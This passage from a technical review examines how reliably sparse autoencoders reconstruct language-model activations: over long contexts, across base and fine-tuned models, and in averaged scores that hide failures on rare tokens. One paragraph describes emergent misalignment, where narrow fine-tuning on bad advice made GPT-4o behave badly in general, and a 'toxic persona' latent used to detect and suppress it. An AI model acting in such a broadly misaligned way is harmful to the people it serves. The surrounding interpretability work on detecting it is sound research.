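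Lubana and colleagues designed an alternative that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part for what is new. On Gemma-2-2B it explained 79% of the variance on web text, 75% on code and 73% on stories, compared with 79%, 75% and 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. If growing context caused much of an SAE's error, we would expect a larger gain from a method built to handle it. But these are averages over all positions, so an improvement late in the text might not show. They measured how activations change with position, but they don't report reconstruction error by position.

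### Past the training length

The gradual rise in error differs from what researchers found when they ran SAEs on sequences longer than those the SAEs were trained on. The 2024 study that tested GPT-2 Small on LAMBADA used public SAEs trained on OpenWebText in sequences of 128 tokens. The researchers also ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through the model in sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model's maximum, and scored each position separately.

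Reconstruction error and L0 followed ordinary trends up to position 128. Past that point both rose sharply, so the SAEs used more latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The loss increase from splicing followed the same pattern. The problem was worst in the early layers (about 1 to 4), while SAEs in the last layers worked fairly well up to about 200 tokens.

The text came from the SAEs' own training source, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain the result. Activation size can't explain it either, because vectors at late positions were very slightly shorter than those at early ones. A growing number of features also doesn't explain why the curves turned upward so close to the training length. In Gemma 2, error leveled off over the same range of positions.

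In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. GPT-2 got 41.9% of 1,000 questions right. With an SAE spliced into an early layer, accuracy fell to about zero, while late-layer SAEs preserved about two thirds of it. On LAMBADA's shorter passages, early-layer SAEs had preserved accuracy better than late-layer ones. However, some of the stories produced unusually long activation vectors in layers 2 to 5, and the SAEs did badly on these, so context length may not be the only cause.

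One reader suggested that the SAEs could not represent GPT-2's positional embeddings. GPT-2 marks each token's position by adding a learned vector to the token's embedding, with a different vector for each of the 1,024 positions. Most of these vectors are absent from the training data of an SAE trained on 128-token sequences. The reader proposed adding the correct positional vector back when splicing in the reconstruction. If fidelity recovered, the missing vector would have been the cause of the low fidelity.

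The researcher who replied agreed that this probably explained most of the error at layer 0, where the SAE's input is just the token embedding plus the positional one. But activations in later layers were about ten times as long. A positional vector a tenth as long as the activation has only 1% of its squared length, so failing to reconstruct it would add little error directly.

This reply is a good argument against the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't rule out an indirect effect. An unfamiliar positional component could make the encoder activate the wrong latents, and the error from these could be much larger than the component itself. The rise in L0 fits this better than it fits a missing direction, which would not be expected to activate more latents. Early layers may also use the positional vector to compute other signals that were absent from the SAE's training data. Nobody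 in the discussion reported trying the proposed test, which would have corrected only the direct error.

Many newer models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, encode position inside the attention calculation instead of adding a positional vector to the residual stream, but their activations still carry information about position. Delisle and Tan trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its middle-layer activation in eight models, again on passages of up to 128 tokens. On new articles, the regressions explained at least 91% of the variance in every model, including 95% in Llama-3.1-8B and 96% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE trained on short sequences could therefore encounter unfamiliar positional information in these models too, though these results don't show that its reconstructions would fail as they did in GPT-2.

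### Long documents and conversations

Few measurements show whether the problem persists in current models. The FAST experiments on whole conversations give some indirect evidence that it does not, since limiting the training conversations to 2,048 tokens hardly changed the KL divergence. But that comparison averages over conversations, and if most of them were short, it would include few tokens past the limit.

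*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests a much larger jump in length. It trains an SAE on a model's activations averaged over each turn of a conversation, then applies it to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. Based on example documents, the paper reports that this SAE identified high-level themes more reliably than an ordinary SAE whose latents were summed over all tokens.

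This is encouraging for summarizing long documents, but it doesn't measure fidelity. The averaged SAE receives one vector per document, so it can't show where in the document an ordinary SAE's reconstructions get worse. The ordinary SAE's weaker themes could come from poor reconstruction late in the text or from adding up thousands of latents that respond to individual words.

For long conversations, the most useful measurement would be the error and loss increase at each turn, with the SAE's training length marked. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues named multi-turn conversations as a subject for future evaluation. Neither Lubana and colleagues nor Delisle and Tan report fidelity by turn.

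## Base models compared with fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model can reduce an SAE's fidelity even on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Training new SAEs for every fine-tuned version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse existing ones. The loss in fidelity depends on the model and the score, and it can look very large if the evaluation includes high-norm tokens.

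### Swapping SAEs between a base and a chat model

The July 2024 study that scored prompts and replies separately also included the simplest version of this test. For each of three model families, it trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer and on text from the Pile. It spliced each SAE into both models and scored it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, without a chat template and excluding high-norm tokens.

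| Model | SAE trained on | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | Base | 95 | 1,014 | 68.1% | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Mistral-7B, base | Chat | 72 | 1,502 | 52.6% | 0.28 | 96.82% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | Chat | 101 | 1,054 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | Base | 126 | 1,327 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, base | Base | 22 | 184 | 74.4% | 0.36 | 96.58% |
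| Qwen1.5 0.5B, base | Chat | 44 | 217 | 69.9% | 0.38 | 96.47% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | Chat | 27 | 198 | 76.1% | 0.43 | 95.75% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | Base | 18 | 344 | 59.2% | 0.24 | 97.64% |
| Gemma 2B, base | Base | 39 | 80 | 77.6% | 0.45 | 95.63% |
| Gemma 2B, base | Chat | 6,928 | 855,916 | −266,213% | 96.19 | −832% |
| Gemma 2B, chat | Chat | 60 | 302 | 79.1% | 0.06 | 99.40% |
| Gemma 2B, chat | Base | 219 | 40,534 | −1,499% | 6.99 | 25.32% |

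In the Mistral chat model, the base SAE recovers 98.85% of the loss and the matched SAE 99.01%. Scores like these led the researchers to conclude that base SAEs transfer surprisingly well. The gap in explained variance is wider, at 60.9% compared with 69.2%, which means the base SAE leaves 27% more variance unexplained. But the loss it fails to recover is also 16% larger (1.15% compared with 0.99%), so the two scores disagree less than they seem to. The decline in loss recovered looks negligible only because zeroing the activations, the baseline for that score, raises the loss so much.

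In the Qwen chat model, the base SAE has 74% more squared error than the matched SAE, yet it adds less to the loss. A likely reason is that fine-tuning made Qwen worse at predicting the Pile, raising its normal loss there from 2.29 to 2.99. An SAE trained on the base model may leave out part of what fine-tuning changed, which would push the chat model's predictions back towards those of the base model. Undoing some of the fine-tuning in this way would improve the loss, because the base model predicts this text better. The same change would count as an error if measured by KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions.

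The number of active latents also affects the comparison. In the Mistral and Qwen models, the transferred SAE explains 4.5 to 16.9 percentage points less variance than the matched one. The two largest gaps are for the chat SAE in base Mistral and the base SAE in the Qwen chat model, where the transferred SAE activates fewer latents than the matched one. In the other two cases, it activates more latents, and the gaps are 4.5 and 8.3 points. Some of the lost variance may therefore come from a change in sparsity, which retuning the SAE's thresholds could correct.

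Gemma 2B is the exception. The base SAE's squared error in the chat model is about 16 times the variance, and the loss rises from 3.13 to 10.12 nats. The chat SAE does far worse in the base model, where it activates more than a fifth of its 32,768 latents on an average token and raises the loss to 98 nats. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. The researchers found that fine-tuning had changed Gemma 2B's weights by an unusually large amount compared with other models. That is consistent with the failure, but results from one model aren't enough to determine how large a change an SAE can tolerate.

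Gemma 2 did not have this problem. Lieberum and colleagues trained extra SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using their usual pretraining documents with the chat template's markers added. They had the chat model write 1,024 replies and scored both kinds of SAE on them. The base SAEs increased the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but the gap in FVU was larger.

The loss increase on these replies is better evidence of transfer than Qwen's loss on the Pile. The researchers sampled the replies at temperature 1, which means drawing each token from the model's own probabilities. On such text, the average loss increase equals the KL divergence, so an SAE can't get a good score by restoring the base model's predictions.

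Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new chat features that hardly affect next-token prediction. An SAE trained on the base model would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but not the loss. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the chat model's activations differ only in their typical length. Rescaling the activations to the base model's length reduced L0 but gave a very slightly worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

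### Putting the high-norm tokens back

The July 2024 study also scored the Mistral and Qwen chat models on the Pile with every token included. The table adds a third SAE, made by briefly training the base SAE further on the chat model.

| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Matched | 101 | 1,054 | 69.4% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
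| Mistral-7B | Base | 170 | 724,350 | 32.2% | 0.14 | 98.38% |
| Mistral-7B | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 1,189 | 65.4% | 0.11 | 98.75% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Matched | 28 | 198 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 95.73% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base | 46 | 67,934 | −160.2% | 0.70 | 93.08% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 215 | 74.2% | 0.39 | 96.06% |

High-norm tokens make up about 0.2% of the text, but including them multiplies the base SAE's squared error in Mistral by 546. Its explained variance drops by 29 percentage points, and its loss-recovered score drops by half a point. The matched SAE's scores hardly change.

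The drop in explained variance is much too small to have come from the pooled formula. Both SAEs are evaluated on the same Mistral activations, so they share a denominator. The base SAE's squared error is 687 times the matched SAE's, so its unexplained variance should also be 687 times as large, but it is only 2.2 times as large (67.8% compared with 30.6%). The researchers must have averaged many separate ratios, most likely one per token, which gives high-norm tokens the same weight as other tokens.

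These tokens account for the whole drop, even with so little weight. They make up only 0.22% of tokens but lower a per-token average by 29 points, so the error on each must average about 130 times that token's squared distance from the mean. The reconstruction must be many times too long. The pooled formula would have given an explained variance thousands of percent below zero.

The L0 values suggest that the reconstructions become so long because each high-norm token activates thousands of latents. In Mistral, the base SAE's average L0 is 126 without the high-norm tokens and 170 with them. Since so few tokens cause the rise, each must activate about 20,000 latents. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 17,000 latents, half the dictionary. These SAEs have a ReLU and no limit on the number of active latents, so encoder outputs grow with the length of the activation. A very long vector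 in a direction slightly unlike those in the training data can push thousands of latents above zero, and the decoder adds up their contributions.

The loss increase is much less extreme because an error at one token, however large, can do only limited harm to the predictions. The model rescales its vectors, so a reconstruction that is far too long may do little damage if it points in roughly the right direction. Loss recovered makes the harm look smaller still, because it measures the loss increase against the much larger increase from zeroing the activations. In Mistral, the loss increase rises by 40%, from 0.10 to 0.14 nats, but zeroing the activations would add 8.67 nats, so loss recovered falls by only half a percentage point. In Qwen, the loss increase nearly triples, from 0.24 to 0.70 nats, and loss recovered falls by 4.6 percentage points.

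### Fine-tuning the SAE as well

A short period of extra training removes most of this error. The Mistral base SAE's squared error on all tokens fell from 724,350 to 1,189 after further training on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch. The matched SAE's error was 1,054. For Qwen, 2.5 million activations reduced the error from 67,934 to 215.

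For this training, the researchers kept the learning rate and sparsity penalty from the original run but cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256. With these smaller batches, the Mistral SAE received about a tenth as many updates as in full training, from less than 1% of the data. About 11,000 of the 5 million activations it trained on would have been high-norm. High-norm activations nearly all point in the same direction, so a few thousand examples should be plenty for the SAE to learn them.

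The extra training also improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens. The Mistral base SAE had explained 60.9% of the variance with high-norm tokens excluded. After the extra training, it explained 65.4% on all tokens, which closed about half the gap to the matched SAE, and it used a third fewer latents than before. High-norm tokens barely affect a per-token average once the SAE reconstructs them well, so most of this gain must come from ordinary tokens. In Qwen, the extra training closed nearly 90% of the gap.

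The researchers did not check whether the repaired latents were as easy to interpret as those of an SAE trained from scratch. They also did not try the repair on Gemma 2B, where transfer failed completely. They used text from the Pile, so the method did not address the mismatch between web text and chats. The repair is also a drawback when comparing a base and a chat model latent by latent, because the comparison requires the same dictionary for both and extra training changes what the latents respond to.

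*Resa* (2025) also fine-tunes a pre-trained SAE, using activations from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It then uses the SAE in training another model to reason. Its aim is to transfer the reasoning ability, so any success in the second model is only indirect evidence of the SAE's fidelity.

### Similar activations or the same features used differently

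The July 2024 researchers took successful transfer as a sign that base and chat models have very similar residual streams. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for an AI safety course, compared the activations directly. It took public SAEs trained on the base versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B and tested them on a fine-tuned version of each from other developers. One had been fine-tuned on Python code and the other on mathematics problems. The test text came from the SAEs' training data, and the variance and loss scores exclude high-norm tokens.

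| Model | Cosine similarity to base | L0 | Explained variance | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | | 83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B, base | | 54 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B, Python code | 0.669 | 85 | −10.27 | 4.21 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The SAE transferred to the model whose activations had barely changed direction, but failed in the one where they had changed a lot. Even in the mathematics model, the unexplained variance rose by nearly a third, while the loss increase hardly changed.

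Two models are too few to establish a rule, and Gemma 2B had already proved unusual. The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, so the SAE was tested after two rounds of fine-tuning in Gemma's case and only one in Mistral's. The project has no scores for the chat version. The failure may therefore have little to do with the training on code.

The project also compared how strongly individual latents fired on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. In Mistral, the two strengths had an average correlation of 0.958 across a sample of 1,000 latents that fired neither very rarely nor very often. In Gemma, the average was 0.39, but about a tenth of the latents had a correlation above 0.8. Almost half of Gemma's latents never fired on the base model's activations. Nearly all of these fired in the Python model, though the sampled ones fired only weakly.

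Galichin and colleagues argue that the similarity between the two models' activations only partly explains why FVU rose by just 2–3% when they replaced the base model with the chat model. They propose that the chat model's activations still consist of the base model's features, but that these features activate in different contexts and with different strengths, which they call feature drift. A base SAE could then reconstruct a chat activation well even if that activation differed considerably from the base model's activation for the same token.

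The 2–3% change is smaller than the one in the July 2024 experiment, where the base SAE's explained variance fell by 7 points in Mistral and 15 in Qwen when the chat model replaced the base model. This could be because Galichin and colleagues used TopK SAEs, whose L0 can't change between models, and measured the effect of the model only on chats. Fine-tuning may affect how a model handles the Pile more than how it handles chats, since a chat model rarely sees raw documents during fine-tuning.

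Galichin and colleagues also trained matched SAEs on the chat models' activations from chats. The base SAEs' FVU was about 9% higher than the matched SAEs' FVU. The matched SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might be wider with equal training.

To test feature drift, the researchers ran 10 million tokens of SlimPajama through each pair of models. They kept the tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers, taking the median over the models. For these tokens they calculated an "explained ratio",

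$$\text{ER} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7 in all the models and layers.

On the tokens whose activations fine-tuning changed most, the SAE's squared error was still 30% to 70% of the squared difference between the two models. This error ratio (ER) would be 1 if the SAE simply returned the base activation, so the results rule that out, but they guarantee little more. The part of the error along the base-to-chat difference can't be longer than the whole error, so the SAE must reproduce at least $1-\sqrt{\text{ER}}$ of the change in that direction. That is 45% for a ratio of 0.3 and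 only 16% for a ratio of 0.7.

Selecting tokens by how far they moved also lowers the ratio automatically. If two activations have equal length $\ell$ and cosine similarity $c$, the squared distance between them is $2(1-c)\ell^2$. Suppose the SAE's squared error is always 20% of $\ell^2$. The ratio is then

$$\text{ER}=\frac{0.2}{2(1-c)},$$

which is 1 at a cosine of 0.9, 0.5 at 0.8 and 0.33 at 0.7. The SAE is equally accurate in all three cases, but its score improves as the models move apart. By keeping only tokens with a cosine below 0.9, the researchers made a ratio below 1 likely for any reasonably accurate SAE.

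A more direct test would compare the SAE's FVU on the selected tokens between the chat model and the base model. Galichin and colleagues say that the SAE reconstructs these tokens well, but they base this on FVU averaged over all tokens, and on chats instead of SlimPajama. A small rise in average FVU can come from a large rise on a minority of tokens. If FVU rose by 2.5 points overall and the whole rise fell on 17% of tokens with typical variance, FVU on those tokens would rise by about 15 points.

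Their other measure is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per token, the two models therefore shared between 18 and 67 of them. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning reassigns existing features to new contexts.

Lubana and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, TopK SAEs can also switch latents when an activation changes only slightly. To tell how much of the turnover in latents comes from fine-tuning, one would need to know how many latents change when the base activation moves in a random direction, as far as fine-tuning moves it.

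The two accounts are compatible. The base and chat activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more on at least 83% of tokens, and this similarity alone may explain most of the transfer. Feature drift plausibly explains some of the rest. Galichin and colleagues support it with an experiment on refusals, and they cite earlier research in which a direction that already existed in a base model made it backtrack, a behavior that reasoning fine-tuning then strengthened. But the part of the difference that the SAE doesn't reproduce could still contain new features, as Lieberum and colleagues suggested, and the explained ratio doesn't distinguish these from ordinary reconstruction error.

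### Narrow fine-tuning in newer models

Turning a base model into a chat model takes a large and varied dataset, while many later fine-tunes teach a single task. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. Chopra then measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on held-out examples, and did the same for the latents of Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. These SAEs had 262,144 latents each and had been trained on the chat model before this fine-tuning.

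| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the activations, but it changed the latents a great deal, especially at layer 22 of 26. Much of that change came early in training. On logical inference, the similarity of the layer 22 latents had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples.

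Base and fine-tuned activations can have a cosine of 0.96 despite a large change if they all share a big component that fine-tuning leaves alone. Suppose this component holds 90% of the squared length. The total cosine is then $0.9 + 0.1c$, where $c$ is the cosine of the remaining parts. For a total of 0.96, $c$ is 0.6, about as low as the similarity of the latents. An SAE can represent the shared component with its constant term or a few latents, so the other latents would show the change much more clearly than the raw vectors do. This also weakens any test that uses the raw cosine to predict whether an SAE will transfer.

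If fine-tuning changes what the model represents, a good SAE should activate different latents, so low similarity between latents doesn't mean that the SAE has lost fidelity. Reconstruction error on the same examples would show whether the SAE still fits. The results still give a reason to be careful with late layers, because the July 2024 experiment tested only middle layers and the deepest layers in the study by Galichin and colleagues were about three quarters of the way through each model, while layer 22 is about 85% of the way through Gemma 3 1B.

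Task-specific fine-tuning can ruin reconstruction, at least in vision models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, the image and text model, raised the original SAE's FVU above 1, which means its reconstructions were worse than always returning the mean. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones partly reversed the shift.

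The paper also reports that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts, judging by how many latents the original and fine-tuned models shared. But with an FVU above 1, the latents no longer describe the activations. The model may still represent many of these concepts in directions that the old encoder doesn't detect. Any comparison of latents before and after fine-tuning has this weakness if the SAE reconstructs either model's activations badly.

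Results for diffusion language models are more encouraging. These models start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on two such models and applied base SAEs to an instruction-tuned version. It reports that the features stayed stable through instruction tuning.

Two features of the scoring could make transfer look better than it is. The scoring measures explained variance relative to zero instead of the mean, which raises the score. In early layers, splicing in an SAE can also lower a diffusion model's loss even without transfer, so a small loss increase there is weak evidence of fidelity.

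Researchers already rely on SAEs transferring to fine-tuned models when they study harmful fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied one SAE to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, then looked for the latents whose average activation had changed. One of them seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting that direction from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment.

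This intervention is good evidence about that latent, and it doesn't depend on the SAE reconstructing everything else. The search for changed latents is more vulnerable to poor reconstruction, because it can find only concepts in the dictionary. If fine-tuning had also created a new direction, the change would have gone into the reconstruction error or shown up as small changes in unrelated latents. Measuring FVU on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning would give some idea of how much the search could have missed.

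## What an averaged score can hide

The small rise in average FVU that Galichin and colleagues found could have come from a much larger rise on a minority of tokens. Any averaged score can hide a loss of fidelity like this, and the loss can be severe if it affects only a small slice of the data.

### How a small slice disappears

Suppose that on one token in 1,000 an SAE does no better than returning the mean activation, so FVU on that slice is 1.0. On all other tokens FVU is 0.20. If the activations vary equally in both groups, the overall score is

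$$0.001\times 1.0 + 0.999\times 0.20 = 0.2008.$$

The same is true of the loss increase. If splicing adds 0.10 nats on ordinary tokens and 5.0 on the slice, the average is 0.105. An increase of 5 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 148, so the model has in effect stopped working on the slice.

A change of 0.0008 in FVU would go unnoticed, because two training runs of the same SAE can differ by more. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained five SAEs on a tiny story-writing model, changing only the random starting weights, and their FVUs ranged from 0.1425 to 0.1467.

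The assumption of equal variance matters because high-norm tokens can dominate FVU even when they are rare, as Delisle and Tan showed. But the tokens an auditor cares about, such as those that determine whether a model refuses a request, may have ordinary norms and so get no extra weight.

The average KL divergence limits how many tokens can have a large divergence, but only loosely. KL divergence is never negative, so the share of tokens with a divergence of at least $t$ can't exceed the average divided by $t$. An average of 0.1 nats therefore allows up to 2% of tokens to have a divergence of 5 nats or more. The average loss increase sets no such limit, because tokens where splicing lowers the loss can cancel tokens where it raises the loss.

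A failure that affects few tokens can still affect many replies. If one token in 1,000 fails, independently of the others, then 39% of 500-token replies contain at least one failure. If failures cluster, fewer replies are affected, but each affected reply contains more failures.

### How much a clean sample rules out

An evaluator could look at tokens one by one and count as a failure any error above a chosen cut-off. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the sample has $n$ independent tokens. The chance of finding no failures is $(1-p)^n$, and this falls to 5% when

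$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So a clean sample of 3,000 tokens shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

Real samples show less than this, because tokens in the same document share a subject, a style and much of their context. If each document has $m$ tokens and failures within a document have correlation $\rho$, a common approximation for the number of independent tokens is

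$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If tokens in the same document have a correlation of only 0.1, a million tokens from 1,000 documents carry as much information as about 9,900 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore rises from three in a million to about three in 10,000.

In the November 2024 comparison of chats and the Pile, each score came from 20 examples of 2,048 tokens. That is about 41,000 tokens, but for a problem that affects whole examples, the sample size is 20. Finding no such problem in those 20 would rule out only that it affects more than about 14% of examples.

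*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* handles this correctly by treating documents as the independent units. In its main comparison, the standard error was 0.0018 from sampling documents and 0.0038 from the random starts of five SAEs. More test documents would reduce only the document-sampling error. No number of them would show how the SAEs perform on a kind of input that the evaluation text doesn't contain.

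### Errors that recur on the same tokens

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE reconstruction errors are far from random. If the errors were like random noise, unrelated to what a token means, SAEs would not reconstruct any slice of text much worse than another. The paper studied released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of the Pile, and left out the first 200 positions of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

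A linear regression from the activation $x$ to the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on another 97,000, explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in error size. It was less accurate in the first and last few layers. A second regression, which predicted the error vector itself, explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in that vector.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a larger SAE accurately reconstructs the tokens that a smaller one reconstructs poorly. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAEs with about 60 active latents per token and between 16,000 and a million latents in total. They multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant to predict the larger SAE's error. The predictions were best for SAEs of similar size but stayed good across the whole range. The larger SAEs are better overall, with the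 fitted curve for average FVU falling from about 0.31 to 0.22 over this range, but they still do worst on mostly the same tokens.

Part of this pattern could come from the length of the activation vector, since the error wasn't divided by that length and longer vectors can have larger errors. Length can't be the whole explanation, because it predicted the error much less well than the full activation did. The same was true of token identity, except in the first few layers, so how hard a token is to reconstruct seems to depend on its context.

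A larger dictionary may also be unable to remove some of the error. The part that the SAE and the regression together failed to explain stayed at about 12% of the variance at every width. Engels and colleagues also tried to improve on the encoder by searching for the best combination of latents for each token, which lowered total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed this part.

Errors probably also collect in rare concepts, since training favors common ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance but recovered mainly the most frequent features. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

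*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a similar split in GPT-2, using pairs of paraphrases. Common latents responded to the paraphrases almost as reliably as the test could measure, while rare latents were less reliable, especially in wide dictionaries. The test measured the consistency of latents, not reconstruction, but an average over all active latents would hide this split in the same way.

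### Errors in directions the model uses

FVU depends on the length of the error vector, not its direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether the direction matters. He ran 2 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and reconstructed its residual stream activations with public SAEs. At each token he measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, then replaced the activation with a random point at that distance from it.

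The SAE's reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. Errors at many tokens might have reinforced each other, so he repeated the test with only one token replaced, and the ratio at that token was still above two. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

The excess also varied from token to token. Gurnee compared the reconstructions at individual tokens with 500 random points each. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, and others did far more. Tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but he found no link between the excess and how common a token was.

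Readers objected to the random points. Activations don't spread evenly in all directions, and later layers ignore many of the directions in which a random point can lie. For a small error $d$, the divergence is roughly

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose the model uses only 10 of 100 dimensions, all equally. A random error has on average a tenth of its squared length in those 10, so an equally long error that lies entirely within them causes ten times the divergence. One reader even took Gurnee's result as tentative evidence in favor of SAEs, since a dictionary that had found the model's real features would make its mistakes along them. Gurnee replied that this would predict a consistently large excess, and his results varied too much.

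Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the original gap, then replaced the random direction with a better comparison, the difference between two other activations, scaled to the same length. This generally did about as much harm as the SAE's error. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues slightly overstated this result when they later wrote that the effect disappears with this comparison.

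The errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other perturbations made of realistic activation differences, at least in GPT-2 Small. But they are more harmful than random noise of the same size, so a low FVU is a less reliable guide to the model's behavior than it would be if errors pointed in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim also warn that their use of mean KL may oversimplify, because the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined.

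SAEs leave out some information that the model's performance depends on. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a clause separates them. Removing the SAE errors from the part of the network responsible destroyed performance. Restoring a narrow group of SAE latents in later middle layers fully repaired it, which suggests that the errors had carried an earlier stage of the same computation.

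### Better on average, worse on the task

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a second penalty to the usual squared-error penalty in SAE training. It penalizes disagreement between linear probes fitted to the original activations and linear probes fitted to the reconstructions. Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers often use to read a property from a model's activations.

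Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs at block 8 of GPT-2 Small. Each pair had a standard SAE and one trained with the new objective, with the same starting weights and data. The new SAEs had very slightly lower squared error, and the disagreement between probes was about 11% lower. He then spliced each SAE into the model on 2,048 sequences of web text. Average KL divergence was lower with the new SAE in all three pairs, by 0.9%, 2.6% and 2.2%.

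On the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues studied, the order reversed. Over 2,048 prompts, accuracy was between 0.88 and 2.39 percentage points lower with the new SAEs, and the preference for the right name was further from the original model's in all three pairs. The loss of accuracy is small and was measured at one layer of an old model. But it appeared in every pair, and the average on web text did not show it.

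Dilution is enough to explain this. If prompts of this kind made up one token in 1,000 of web text and had typical KL divergence, doubling their divergence would raise the average by 0.1%. Improvements elsewhere were at least nine times as large. Deshpande found the same unevenness when he had the probes predict thousands of random targets. They did clearly better with the new SAE on about 68% of the targets and with the standard one on 9% to 10%.

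*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. The training data was 1.5 billion tokens of images with captions. On held-out captions, the SAEs' loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of SAEs for text-only models.

Rajaram and colleagues then tested the spliced model on three sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they used reconstructions only at the image tokens. When they used reconstructions at every token, accuracy fell to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They suspect the cause is a shift in the data, from captions with simple instructions to complex multiple-choice questions.

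That is plausible, but the SAEs were also extremely sparse, with about five active latents per token. A loss score is also normally measured with the correct preceding text supplied, whereas a model writing an answer continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. If splicing in the SAE gave each generated token a 2% chance of error, only about 36% of 50-token answers would be free of such errors. Measuring loss recovered on the questions would help separate these explanations. If it stayed high while the answers were incoherent, the fault would lie with the score and not only with the choice of captions.

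The good result at image tokens is also weaker than it looks. The same researchers found that zeroing every image token after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, because the text tokens had absorbed the information by then. Three of the five SAEs are at later layers, where even a poor reconstruction of the image tokens might score well.

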